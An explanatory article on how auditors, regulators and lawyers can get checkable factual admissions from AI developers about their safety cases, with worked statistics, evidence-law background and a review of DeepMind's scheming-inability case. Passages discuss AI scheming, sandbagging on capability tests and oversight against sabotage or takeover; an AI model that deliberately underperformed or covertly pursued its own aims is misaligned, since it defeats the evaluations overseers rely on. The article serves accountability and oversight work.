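# Obtaining factual statements about safety evidence from AI developers in audits and regulatory proceedings

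## What a safety case is, and what it means to admit a fact about one

A safety case is a document in which a company argues, step by step and from evidence, that its system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft for decades, and some AI developers, the companies that train or release large models, have begun to write them. Most of the evidence is on the developer's servers and in the memories of its staff. An examiner, meaning anyone who questions a developer about its safety evidence, such as an auditor, government official or lawyer in court, therefore depends on the developer to say which tests it ran, what it found and what it did next. Getting answers that examiners can check and that the company cannot later disown is both an engineering and a legal problem.

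### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally shown that a product was safe by following design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to doubt that following rules made companies examine the dangers of their own systems. Safety cases spread as the alternative because they require a company to explain why its system is safe.

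*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gave one of the earliest accounts of what a safety case would contain for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Clymer and colleagues had published another earlier the same year. For Buhl and colleagues, the defining feature is an argument about outcomes. The developer has to explain why its test results add up to acceptable safety, so handing over the results alone or a checklist of good practices is not enough. The reader assumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. A safety case covers one system, whereas a safety framework is a developer's general plan for managing risk across all its models. In the safety case, the developer has to justify the framework's thresholds and show that it kept to them.

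AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides a safety case into three layers: a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that links the two. Buhl and colleagues count four parts because they split the claim into an objective and a scope, the conditions under which the objective holds. They sketch an example for an AI assistant that anyone with a free account can use. The claim is that the assistant has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument is that the model could not cause harm on that scale even if it tried, which the developer must support by showing that the model lacks a set of dangerous capabilities, called "red lines". The evidence includes a report on the capability tests, with their methods, results and code, and a report from outside red-teamers, people who attack a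 system to find its faults. The scope includes an expiry condition, which requires the developer to write a new case once better prompting and further training have improved the model beyond the margin the case allows.

Buhl and colleagues offered this as an illustration and did not claim that a case of this shape would be sound. It does show what an examiner can check. Whether a risk is acceptable is a judgement that no log can settle, but logs can show whether the red-teamers tested the version that the developer released, or how much training the model has had since the tests. The middle layer shows the examiner which of those facts the conclusion depends on. Feakins and colleagues found one published template with no argument linking the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. A reader of such a case cannot tell which test result would have counted against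 the claim.

### Who writes it, who reviews it and who decides

In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and the result goes to the decision-maker, such as the board of directors or a regulator. One body can both review and decide, as regulators of nuclear power and petrochemical installations do when they approve a safety case before licensing a plant.

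At OpenAI, most of these roles fall inside one organisation. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an aspiration. 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A second member of staff looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors are to have enough access to verify the argument. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) was describing safety cases as a process the company had introduced.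 An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's risk decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

How much a safety case proves is disputed. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, although most practitioners think it does, and that critics have long warned of false assurance. Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases more specifically, arguing that developers tend to test a finished model, find nothing alarming and conclude that it is safe to release. Aircraft engineers would not accept this reasoning, because they judge an aircraft's safety by decisions made throughout its design and treat a test flight that ends without a crash as only one piece of evidence. If this criticism is right, an examiner would need to ask about the choices a developer made during training and the versions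 it gave up on, as well as the final round of tests.

### What an admission is

In the law of evidence, an admission is a party's own statement, which the other side may use against that party. The term is broader than in everyday speech, where it means a confession.

American federal courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement that someone made outside the courtroom and that a party now offers as proof that its content is true. Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence takes an opposing party's statements out of that ban. The text and drafting notes that GovInfo (2013), the US government's publishing service, carries list five kinds. Three of them matter most for a company:

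- a statement by someone whom the company authorised to speak on the subject;
- a statement by an employee, during the employment, on a matter within the scope of the job;
- a statement by someone else that the company adopted as its own.

The statement need not have hurt the company when the speaker made it, and the speaker need not have had first-hand knowledge. The rule's drafters also noted that a company's books and records can be used against it even if the company never meant outsiders to read them. An engineer's internal message saying that the team never ran the last round of tests could therefore qualify as readily as a signed letter to a regulator, and so could a sentence in a published safety case.

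The Michigan Supreme Court explained the reason for the state's version of the rule in a 1989 decision quoted on the Michigan Courts website: "You said it; you're stuck with it." A party cannot use the rule to put its own statements into evidence, according to Indiana University's teaching material, so a developer cannot use it to offer its own safety case as proof that its model is safe. A newer text of the rule, in the University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*, extends it to a party whose liability derives directly from the original speaker or the speaker's employer, which can matter when one company takes over another's liabilities. Whether the rule covers statements by a party's outside lawyers is less settled, according to *Outside Counsel Statements and the Party Exception to Hearsay* (Ahmad, McDermott and Ellis, 2020). Some American courts have admitted such statements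 against the client, though courts have generally urged caution. This matters because developers often answer official questions through law firms.

The rule decides whether a court may consider the statement. The company can still bring evidence that its employee was wrong, so "stuck with it" overstates the effect a little.

Auditors use the idea more loosely, to mean a factual statement that the developer has put on the record, so that the auditor can cite it and hold the company to it. The form of the record can matter. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Apollo's account of the terms. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can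 establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. In an American court, an employee's informal remark might count against the company without formal attestation.

A developer can make either kind of admission and still deny that it broke a rule. Suppose it states that it did not test a model for biological-weapons risk before its own staff began to use it. Test logs could show whether that is true, but whether it was a breach depends on what the developer was required to do. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that the company has released externally. It applies to internal models only in some cases, and then only to the risk that arises when a model circumvents oversight. Under a framework with that scope, the missing biological test would break no commitment. Under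 a statute that required the test before any use, the same fact would be most of the case against the developer.

### Four settings for the same question

Examiners put factual questions to developers in four main settings. They can word a question the same way in each, but the consequences of not answering and the audience for the answer differ.

| Setting | Who asks | What happens on refusal | Who sees the answer |
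|---|---|---|---|
| Audit by agreement | An auditor or evaluator under contract with the developer | No penalty beyond the contract; the auditor may report the gap if the terms allow it | The audit team; the public may get a report, sometimes with redactions |
| Audit required by law | An independent auditor whose work a statute requires | The auditor can qualify or withhold its opinion, and a regulator may act on that | The auditor and usually the regulator; publication depends on the statute |
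| Regulator's investigation | Officials with statutory powers to demand documents and answers | A fine or a court order, depending on the law | Agency staff, usually in confidence unless the agency publishes a decision or sues |
| Lawsuit or legislative hearing | The opposing side's lawyers, or legislators | A court can compel an answer and punish defiance; a legislature may issue a subpoena | The other side and the judge, often the public later; hearings are usually public |

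When an audit is done under a contract, the developer can negotiate in advance which questions the auditor may ask, but under a statute the legislature has already settled at least part of that list. Regulators have their own instruments, such as the European Commission's request for information and the American civil investigative demand, a subpoena that an agency can issue before it brings a lawsuit.

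An answer given in one setting can also be used in another. If a plaintiff's lawyer obtains an audit file, what the developer's staff told the auditor may become an admission in court, unless some legal protection covers the file. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could later use a safety case to judge whether a developer was negligent in releasing a model. A developer's lawyers will have this in mind when they review an answer to a friendly auditor, which is one reason even voluntary answers can be vague.

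### Why outsiders depend on the developer's statements

Anyone can test a released model within the limits the developer sets on its use, but much of what a safety case relies on cannot be observed in the released product.

Test logs are the plainest example. OpenAI's September guidelines, as 卜 reports them, require the company to keep tamper-proof records of how its AI agents behave in training, in evaluation and in internal use. After a serious incident, employees can apply to see the raw records. The public will receive the investigation's conclusions, a post-mortem and the list of operational improvements, so readers have to trust the company's account of the logs. Published numbers can raise the same problem. OpenAI has released figures for its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*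 (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, notes that these figures come from the company's internal code and that third parties cannot verify them.

Abandoned and interrupted runs are even harder to see from outside, because there may be no product to test. OpenAI stated in November that it had paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The public therefore knows about the pause, but an examiner has to ask which result prompted it and whether an earlier run had given the same result without leading to a pause.

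A developer may also hold many versions of a model that it never releases. Checkpoints, the copies saved at intervals during training, can behave differently from the final version, and staff may use an internal model for months. According to thezvi, OpenAI agreed to share resources with its assessors, including checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and conversations with the engineers responsible. Without such an agreement, or a legal power to demand the same access, an outsider cannot tell whether the test results in a safety case come from the model that people are using.

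Records of internal dissent may be the most informative of these, since the people who object usually know the system well. From a dissent report of the kind OpenAI now prescribes, an examiner could learn which weaknesses the company knew about when it went ahead. A veto would show that a senior reviewer found the case inadequate. An outsider learns of either only if the company or one of its employees discloses it.

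Requiring developers to publish more documents would reduce the information gap between them and regulators but not close it. Buhl and colleagues point out that developers have more information than regulators and have it earlier, and that some of what their staff know is tacit and hard to convey even when the law requires them to share it. An examiner can obtain that tacit knowledge only by questioning the people who have it.

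## Telling facts from judgements in a safety case

A developer might write in a safety case, "We tested the model thoroughly, it never completed an attack, and we met our legal obligations." An examiner with the test logs can check only the second claim. Whether the testing was thorough depends on a standard the sentence doesn't state, and whether the company met its obligations depends on what the law required. A developer can combine these claims without meaning to mislead anyone, but an examiner has to separate them before relying on any of them.

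### Three kinds of statement

A factual statement is one that records, witnesses or a repeated test could show to be true or false. An examiner can recognise one by naming the evidence that would settle it. For example, transcripts would settle whether the model ever completed an attack in testing. A factual statement can still be false, so "we ran 500 tests" is factual even if the log contains only 50.

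An evaluative claim is a judgement about what the facts amount to, such as "adequate" or "low risk". To identify one, the examiner asks whether two competent people who have read the same records and agree about everything in them could still disagree about the statement. If they could, it is a judgement. For example, one might call a model low-risk because it passed every safety test, while the other thinks the tests were too easy.

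A legal conclusion is a statement that someone did or did not meet a legal duty. Unlike a factual statement, it can become true or false when the legislature rewrites the law, even if every record stays the same. A new statute could make it a breach to skip a biological test, but it could not change whether the developer ran the test. How far officials can compel a company to state the conclusion as well as the fact is a separate legal question.

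The usual form of a safety case makes it harder to tell facts from judgements. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true/false statement about a property of some object. "The model failed 50 tests" and "the model is safe enough to release" both fit that definition. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a template whose main claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Checking that claim requires first deciding how much risk is acceptable.

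Setting a threshold turns part of a judgement into a factual claim. An examiner can check "The model succeeded in fewer than 10% of our tests" against the test logs. Choosing 10% is still a judgement, but the examiner can at least find out who chose it and when.

Undefined words cause similar trouble. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues analysed the system card for GPT-5, the document in which OpenAI described the model's tests and safeguards in August 2025. They found 74 claims and inferred 22 requirements that the company seemed to be trying to meet. OpenAI had defined some important terms, such as "deception", but the researchers had to supply their own definitions of others, including "safeguard", and they took the one for "sycophantic behavior" from Wikipedia. One requirement, on users' emotional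 dependence on the model, rested on OpenAI's stated intention to do more research and included no measurable behaviour. A claim that GPT-5 hallucinates less often than earlier models is easier to check, because a repeated test could refute it once OpenAI has said which tests and models it means. The study covers a single card, and two people did the sorting with a third helping them reach agreement, so other readers might have reached different counts.

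### From the measurement to its meaning

Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases, makes judgement a separate step in the argument. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) treat evidence as a pointer to an observation or experiment, and a claim as a statement about the world. The step that joins the two "documents a human assessment" that the evidence is persuasive.

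In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two claims that sit above the evidence in a safety case. The measured claim comes directly above the evidence and states what the evidence is, and the useful claim comes above that and states what the evidence means. In their example from conventional software, the measured claim is that tests reached a set level of coverage of the program and found no faults. The useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code, meaning instructions that could never run.

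Someone with the test records can confirm the measured claim. To infer the useful claim from it, the engineer needs a reason to believe that tests with that coverage would have exposed any unreachable code. Software engineers can sometimes cite an established theory for such an inference. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, AI evaluation lacks theories that would support quantifiable confidence in a model's behaviour. A developer that infers what its model can do from a test score is therefore relying more on its own judgement.

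Accurate evidence can fail to support a safety claim. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a team that needs to show that its test oracle, which determines whether a test has passed, is sound. The team has validated the oracle extensively against the previous version of the system, but the requirements turn out to have changed "a little" since then. The validation does not cover the changed requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that it has zero value without further information, even though every record of it is accurate.

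A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of a safety case. An undercutting defeater weakens the link between the evidence and the claim without disputing the evidence itself. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false.

To look for both, Bloomfield and Rushby ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure they describe, from Kemeny and Oppenheim, is:

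weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A result close to 1 means the evidence strongly supports the claim, a result near zero means it does not help decide whether the claim is true, and a negative result means it counts against the claim. Because the probabilities are human estimates, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numbers in most cases. Invented numbers can still show how the measure works.

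### Zero successes in 50 runs

Suppose a developer says that its model cannot carry out a multi-step network attack, in which an intruder breaks into one machine and works through the network to a protected one. The developer's staff gave the model 50 attempts on practice networks, and all 50 failed. The developer's safety case contains several kinds of statement.

| Statement | Kind | What would settle it |
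|---|---|---|
| The model succeeded in 0 of 50 runs | Factual | The transcripts and the scoring rule |
| Its success rate is at most about 5.8%, at 95% confidence | A calculation from the count | Arithmetic, if the runs were independent and representative |
| The tests drew out the model's full ability | Evaluative | Nothing can confirm it, though a later success could refute it |
| A success rate of 5.8% is acceptable | Evaluative | No record; someone has to decide |
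| The developer met its statutory duty to assess the model | Legal conclusion | A court or regulator applying the statute |

The count is a fact, but it depends on what the staff counted. Under a strict scoring rule, a model that completed seven steps out of eight has failed. If the staff discarded ten runs because of technical faults, the log should show those runs and the reasons. Another of Bloomfield and Rushby's conditions for a sound test is that the software tested is the actual software, which a version number can confirm.

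The upper bound takes a short calculation. Let p be the model's true chance of success on one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50. The bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

If the true rate were higher than 5.8%, the developer would have had less than one chance in 20 of seeing no successes. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 5.8%. To claim that, the developer would also need to say which rates it thought likely before the tests.

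The 50 runs may not be independent. Suppose they were ten attempts on each of five practice networks, and a model that fails once on a network will always fail on it. The developer then has five independent results, and the same formula with 5 in place of 50 gives an upper bound of about 45%. The log will record how many networks there were, but it is partly a judgement whether they resemble the networks a real attacker would face closely enough for the result to apply to those too.

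Whether the tests drew out the model's full ability matters even more, because the weight formula can give very different results for the same log of 50 failures. If the model cannot carry out the attack, 50 failures are practically certain, so P(e | c) is 1. Suppose instead that the model would succeed one time in five when properly equipped. If the tests did equip it properly, 50 straight failures would have a probability of about one in 70,000, and the weight of the evidence is almost 1. If the staff gave the model poor tools, or if it was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), 50 failures would be nearly certain whether or not it could carry out the attack, and the weight is about zero. An examiner who thinks it equally likely that the tests did or did not draw out the model's full ability gets a weight of about one third.

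Whether a success rate is acceptable depends on how the attack would happen. At a rate of 5.8%, an attacker would have a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once in a dozen tries, and a 95% chance in 50. To bring the upper bound below 1%, a developer would need 299 runs without a success. Testing cannot support rates much lower than this. Bloomfield and Rushby give one failure in a billion hours as an example of the rates needed for extreme risks. By the same kind of calculation, a developer would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure to support such a rate.

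The 95% in the calculation is also easy to mistake for the developer's confidence in its safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare confidence in a case with confidence in a weather forecaster. If a forecaster's predictions of sunshine have been wrong one time in 20, listeners can be 95% confident in the next one, and that figure describes the forecaster's method. The researchers tried to work out such a figure for a small fragment of a cyberattack case with seven parts that all had to hold. Each part needed 99.3% confidence to give 95% overall. At 95% for each part, the total would be about 70% if the parts are independent. This result applies to arguments in which every part must hold, and a case with several separate lines of support for one claim might do better.

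### Statements that are hard to sort

"We found no evidence of deception" is a factual statement about what a company found, and it is false if someone there found some. But a company that never looked can say it truthfully, and a reader is likely to take it as a statement about the model. It also contains a hidden judgement about what counts as evidence, since somebody may have read an odd transcript and decided it did not matter. "Two people read 400 transcripts and marked none as deceptive" is much easier to check. How strongly it supports the safety case depends on whether two people reading 400 transcripts would probably have noticed deception if it had been there.

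"Adequately tested" is a judgement in most safety cases, but it can be a statement of fact. Standards for aircraft software and car electronics set how much rigour each level of risk requires, so an engineer in those industries can use "adequate" to mean "as the standard requires". Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out that no such standard exists for frontier AI, so developers decide for themselves how much assurance is enough. A developer with a written test plan can still make a factual statement, such as "we completed every test in the plan". If a statute requires adequate testing, "adequately tested" in a letter to the regulator is a legal conclusion. An examiner therefore has to consider the setting as well as the wording when deciding whether a statement is factual.

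A single success by anyone disproves a developer's statement that a model cannot carry out an attack, but no number of failed attempts proves it. An examiner can therefore treat the statement as factual when trying to show that the developer is wrong, but should treat it as a judgement when deciding whether to rely on it.

When a developer makes a forecast, no record can yet show whether it is correct. If the developer says that no model it trains in the next four months will cross a danger threshold, the examiner can wait and see. If it says that there is a 3% chance of a crossing, the examiner will learn very little from one outcome, and few developers will have made enough comparable forecasts to have a track record. The examiner can still establish who made the forecast, on what date and from what data. Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose producing some of these estimates with a panel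 of language models that take the role of experts, so that outsiders can repeat the procedure. Repeating it would show that the panel gave the figure, but not that the figure was right.

A statement that a named person held a judgement on a given date is factual, even though the judgement itself is not. "On 3 March the head of safety considered the risk low" is true if the minutes, an email or the person's own testimony support it, even if the risk was in fact high. Such facts can be among the most useful that an examiner obtains, because they show what the company believed when it made its decision and whether anyone inside disagreed. A company can also use them to avoid a question. If asked how risky a model is, it can reply that its experts judged the risk to be low. That may be true, but the examiner learns very little about the model from it. The reply is more useful if the company adds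 what the experts had seen when they made that judgement.

### An outside review of DeepMind's scheming case

A safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 has these problems. In it, Mary Phuong and colleagues argued that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. One branch of the argument is that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning a working knowledge of what it is and where it is running. The other branch uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

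In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined the case using the Assurance 2.0 method. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified the intent of the main claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers. The reviewers praised the case for its clear structure, thoughtful tests and openness about some of its weaknesses.

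The reviewers could not establish what DeepMind meant by "severe harm". The safety case did not define the term, and in another paper DeepMind had described severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity, leaving the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to adopt their own definition: more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Although how much harm society should tolerate is a judgement, DeepMind could have stated as a matter of fact whether its staff had a figure in mind when they wrote the case.

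It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. The case did not specify which teams would use the model, what they would use it for or who would oversee it. The reviewers also could not tell whether the case had informed the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company's model card, a short public description of the model, cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers concluded that the case might have been a research exercise. Access lists and the minutes of a release meeting could probably answer both questions.

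Even the strength of the main claim varied. In the abstract, DeepMind's researchers called the model "almost certainly incapable" of such harm. In the diagram of the argument, they dropped "almost" and did not mention scheming, writing that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". An examiner who wanted to hold the company to its claim would first have to find out which version it stood by.

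The most telling gap was in the evidence for the diagram's claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". The diagram labels this evidence "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat modelling, meaning a systematic analysis of how harm could come about, and no worked examples, case studies or empirical evidence. The closest thing was a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company. A reader who trusted the label would have mistaken this analogy for a finding. DeepMind described threat models for the sabotage of code, research and decisions elsewhere in the paper, but they did not support this premise.

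The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after deploying faulty code. That loss is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both events were also accidents, so they are stronger evidence against the premise as DeepMind worded it than against the narrower idea that oversight catches saboteurs.

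The case also attached test results directly to claims, without the argument Assurance 2.0 requires for why the results support them. When the reviewers weighed the evidence themselves, they found moderate support for the claim that the model did not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. The tests of situational awareness came out the same way. Nine of the eleven checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model could also fail them because it was bad at using tools. The reviewers' ratings are judgements too. They published no numbers for them because they thought the probabilities would be highly subjective, and the two reviewers who did the weighing found the exercise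 more valuable than its results.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge several limits of a review based on public documents. They could show that a hazard log or an analysis of remaining risk was missing from DeepMind's paper, but not that DeepMind had never produced one. They judged the safety case by the standards for a deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used it for one, and some of the omissions matter much less in a research paper. Some of their criticism also depends on the assumptions they made where information was missing. For instance, their finding that the model could affect a very large number of people is strongest if "internal deployment" means all of Google. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to guard against the developer's opposite bias, and one of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, is a creator of the method they used.

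DeepMind had already raised about half of the doubts on the reviewers' list in its own paper, but had not explained why it found the remaining risk acceptable. The reviewers spent much of their time reconstructing material the company may already have had, including a model of the system and an analysis of how it could cause harm. They wrote that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked DeepMind for the missing material before continuing.

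## Writing questions that produce checkable answers

Suppose an examiner asks the developer in the network-attack example, "Did you test the model thoroughly?" The developer can say yes whatever its staff did. If the examiner instead asks how many attempts the staff started between two dates, and how many reached the protected machine, the developer has to give two numbers that someone could check against its logs. To write such questions, an examiner mostly has to work out which true but unhelpful answers a developer could give, and word the question to rule them out.

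### Designing the questions

The examiner first has to specify which model the questions are about. A developer may have several versions under one product name, and the same version can do more with better tools. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether "AI model" in DeepMind's safety case meant only the language model or also its memory, its guardrails and its scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. An examiner can avoid this problem by asking for the version number and a list of the software used with it. Dates need the same care, because "before release" could mean before the first employee used the model or before the first customer did, which may be months apart.

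Words such as "run", "success" and "faulty" need definitions too. If an examiner invents all of them, the company may reply that it keeps no records in that form. Examiners often do better to ask for the definitions the staff used at the time, with their dates, and to use those throughout.

The examiner should next ask for all the test runs, before any selection. If the examiner asks for "the results of your cyber tests", the developer can truthfully hand over only the results it chose to report. Asking for every run that staff started, including those they stopped or set aside, makes this harder. The examiner should wait until then to ask which runs count in the safety case and who picked them, because an examiner who starts with the selected runs may never learn that there were others.

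The examiner should ask for the number of attempts as well as the number of successes. "Fewer than 2% of attempts succeeded" could describe one success in 60 runs or 300 in 20,000, and a developer with the second result knows far more about its model. The examiner should also ask for both numbers for each practice network, because runs on the same network may not be independent.

The examiner can ask which people at the company received a particular result, on what date and in which document, then check the answer against email and meeting records. "Did the company know?" is a poor question because different employees know different things, and it doesn't specify whose knowledge counts.

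An examiner who reads only test results will miss tests that staff planned but never ran. The test plan and its revisions will usually show them. Staff may have had a good reason to drop a test, such as a harder test that made it redundant, so a question about dropped tests should let the developer explain why.

The examiner should also ask what result would have changed the decision. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, argues that a threshold merely describes a model unless something follows from crossing it. The answer is useful if the developer wrote it down before the tests, because a developer asked afterwards can name a result comfortably worse than the one it got. It is also useful to know if the developer wrote nothing down. Barrett and colleagues thought DeepMind should have explained what behaviour would make its safety case invalid,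 partly because the case relied on the absence of abilities, some of which developers are actively trying to improve.

Finally, where a question allows it, the examiner should require "yes", "no" or "unknown, because". The developer can explain its answer but must still give one of the three. "Unknown, because we deleted the logs on 4 May" is checkable and may be more revealing than a yes. If the developer refuses to answer, the examiner should record the refusal and the reason for it, so that nobody later mistakes it for ignorance. Samadi makes a similar distinction when scoring published documents. A topic that is truly outside a document's scope does not count against the developer, an omitted topic earns little or no credit, and a redaction can earn partial credit if the developer explains what it withheld and why.

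This format works only if each question covers one fact. "Did you test the final version and find no successes?" covers two, so a developer that tested only an earlier version could answer "no" without revealing which part was false.

### Ten questions about the network attack

In the invented example, the developer reports in its safety case that the model failed all 50 runs. Testing began on 1 January, and the developer released the model on 20 March. The examiner defines a run as any attempt that staff started, whether or not it finished, and sends these questions.

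| Question | What the answer commits the developer to |
|---|---|
| 1. Which version did staff test, with which tools and instructions, and which version did you release on 20 March? | Two version numbers. If they differ, the developer has to explain why the results apply to the released model. |
| 2. What written rule did staff use to score a success, and when did they write it? | One rule. The developer cannot later reclassify an awkward success as a near miss. |
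| 3. How many runs did staff start between 1 January and 20 March, including any they stopped, repeated or set aside? | A total that the examiner can compare with the logs and the bills for computing. |
| 4. For each practice network, how many runs started, finished and succeeded? | Counts that must add up to that total. |
| 5. Which runs does the safety case count, who chose them, and had that person seen the results? | A named person's choice, and whether the person made it blind. |
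| 6. Which tests in the plan did staff not run, and why? | A complete list of gaps. Another abandoned test in an old plan would show that the list was wrong. |
| 7. Before 20 March, had any employee or contractor seen this model or an earlier version complete the attack? | If "no", a claim that one email could disprove. |
| 8. Who received the results before the decision to release, in which document and on what date? | What the decision-makers had in front of them. |
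| 9. What result had you written down, before testing, as a reason to delay or stop the release? | A decision rule, or the fact that there was none. |
| 10. Did anyone object in writing to the tests or to the conclusion before release? | The existence or absence of recorded dissent, which the examiner can then ask to read. |

None of these questions asks whether the testing was adequate, which the examiner will have to judge.

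The seventh question is the hardest to answer honestly with a plain "no", because nobody can know what every contractor saw. A careful developer will reply "not that we know of". The examiner should then ask which people the company questioned and which message systems it searched, because those are facts too. In an American lawsuit, the other side could make some of these points the subject of formal requests for admission.

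### From documents to a signed statement

A sensible order is to collect documents first, then written answers, then interviews, and finally a signed statement, because each stage limits what the developer can plausibly say at the next.

The examiner can take the company's own names for its tests and versions from the test plan, run log, scoring rule and minutes of the release meeting, and use them in the written questions. The examiner can also compare the answers with these documents, most of which staff wrote before they knew that an examiner would read them. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers work out for themselves how a system could cause harm, and which parts of the safety case look weakest, before reading the developer's views on either. Reading the run log before the safety case protects an examiner in the same way, because it is hard to notice missing runs after accepting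 the safety case's statement that there were 50.

Written answers give the company's position. Engineers and lawyers review them first, so they arrive slowly and are sometimes bland, but the company cannot easily dismiss them as one employee's mistake. Each answer should cite the record that supports it. By the end of this stage, the developer has committed to its numbers and definitions, so the interviews need not begin by settling what counts as a run.

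Interviews can fill gaps in the records. The engineer who set aside a test run can explain what looked wrong with it, and the examiner can ask a follow-up question before anyone has redrafted the first answer. It makes sense to interview people separately, starting with those who ran the tests and then moving to those who relied on the results. If the head of safety then says she knew of no successes, the examiner will already know whether her staff had sent her any.

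The signed statement comes last because people usually find mistakes in the earlier answers. A manager who signs before these are corrected has to retract the statement or defend the mistakes. The final version should be a numbered list of facts, corrected after the interviews, with the run list and a description of the company's searches attached. It should also require the company to report any errors it finds later. It should leave out opinions such as "our testing was rigorous", because signing them adds nothing.

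Requesting documents before interviewing staff shows the developer what interests the examiner, and the staff may have agreed on a story by the time of the interviews. An examiner who suspects concealment may prefer to secure the logs and speak to the engineers on the same day. In an ordinary review, where confusion is more likely than concealment, requesting documents first will usually produce better answers.

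### The 150 excluded runs

Suppose the developer answers the third question with "200". Its safety case counts only 50 runs, so the examiner asks what happened in the other 150. The developer replies that an engineer excluded them as faulty. The examiner then asks how many of the excluded runs reached the protected machine, and the developer says three.

With no successes in 50 runs, the upper bound on the model's success rate was about 5.8%. With three in 200, the bound is the value of p, the true chance of success on one run, at which three or fewer successes would have a probability of 5%:

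Σ C(200, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(200 − k) = 0.05, summing over k = 0, 1, 2 and 3, so p ≈ 0.038

Here C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of 200. The bound has fallen to about 3.8% because the extra runs narrow the range of plausible rates, which lowers the bound by more than the three successes raise it. The developer could correctly say that the full record supports a lower ceiling on the risk than its safety case did.

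Yet "the model never succeeded" is now false, and if the three successes are genuine, so is the claim that the model cannot carry out the attack. The original 50 runs were consistent with a success rate of zero, but the same kind of calculation on all 200 runs gives a lower bound of about 0.4%. The simplest estimate is three in 200, or 1.5%. At that rate, an attacker with 50 tries would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. A developer who argued that the model is incapable of the attack now needs a different argument, perhaps that its safeguards would stop an attacker from making 50 tries.

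It is tempting to conclude that the engineer was hiding the successes, but the numbers are weak evidence of that. If someone had picked 150 of the 200 runs at random, all three successes would have been among them about 42% of the time:

(150 × 149 × 148) / (200 × 199 × 198) ≈ 0.42

The date of the exclusion is more informative. An engineer has a good explanation for the exclusion if they hadn't seen the results and were applying a rule written in December, but not if they wrote the rule the morning after the first success.

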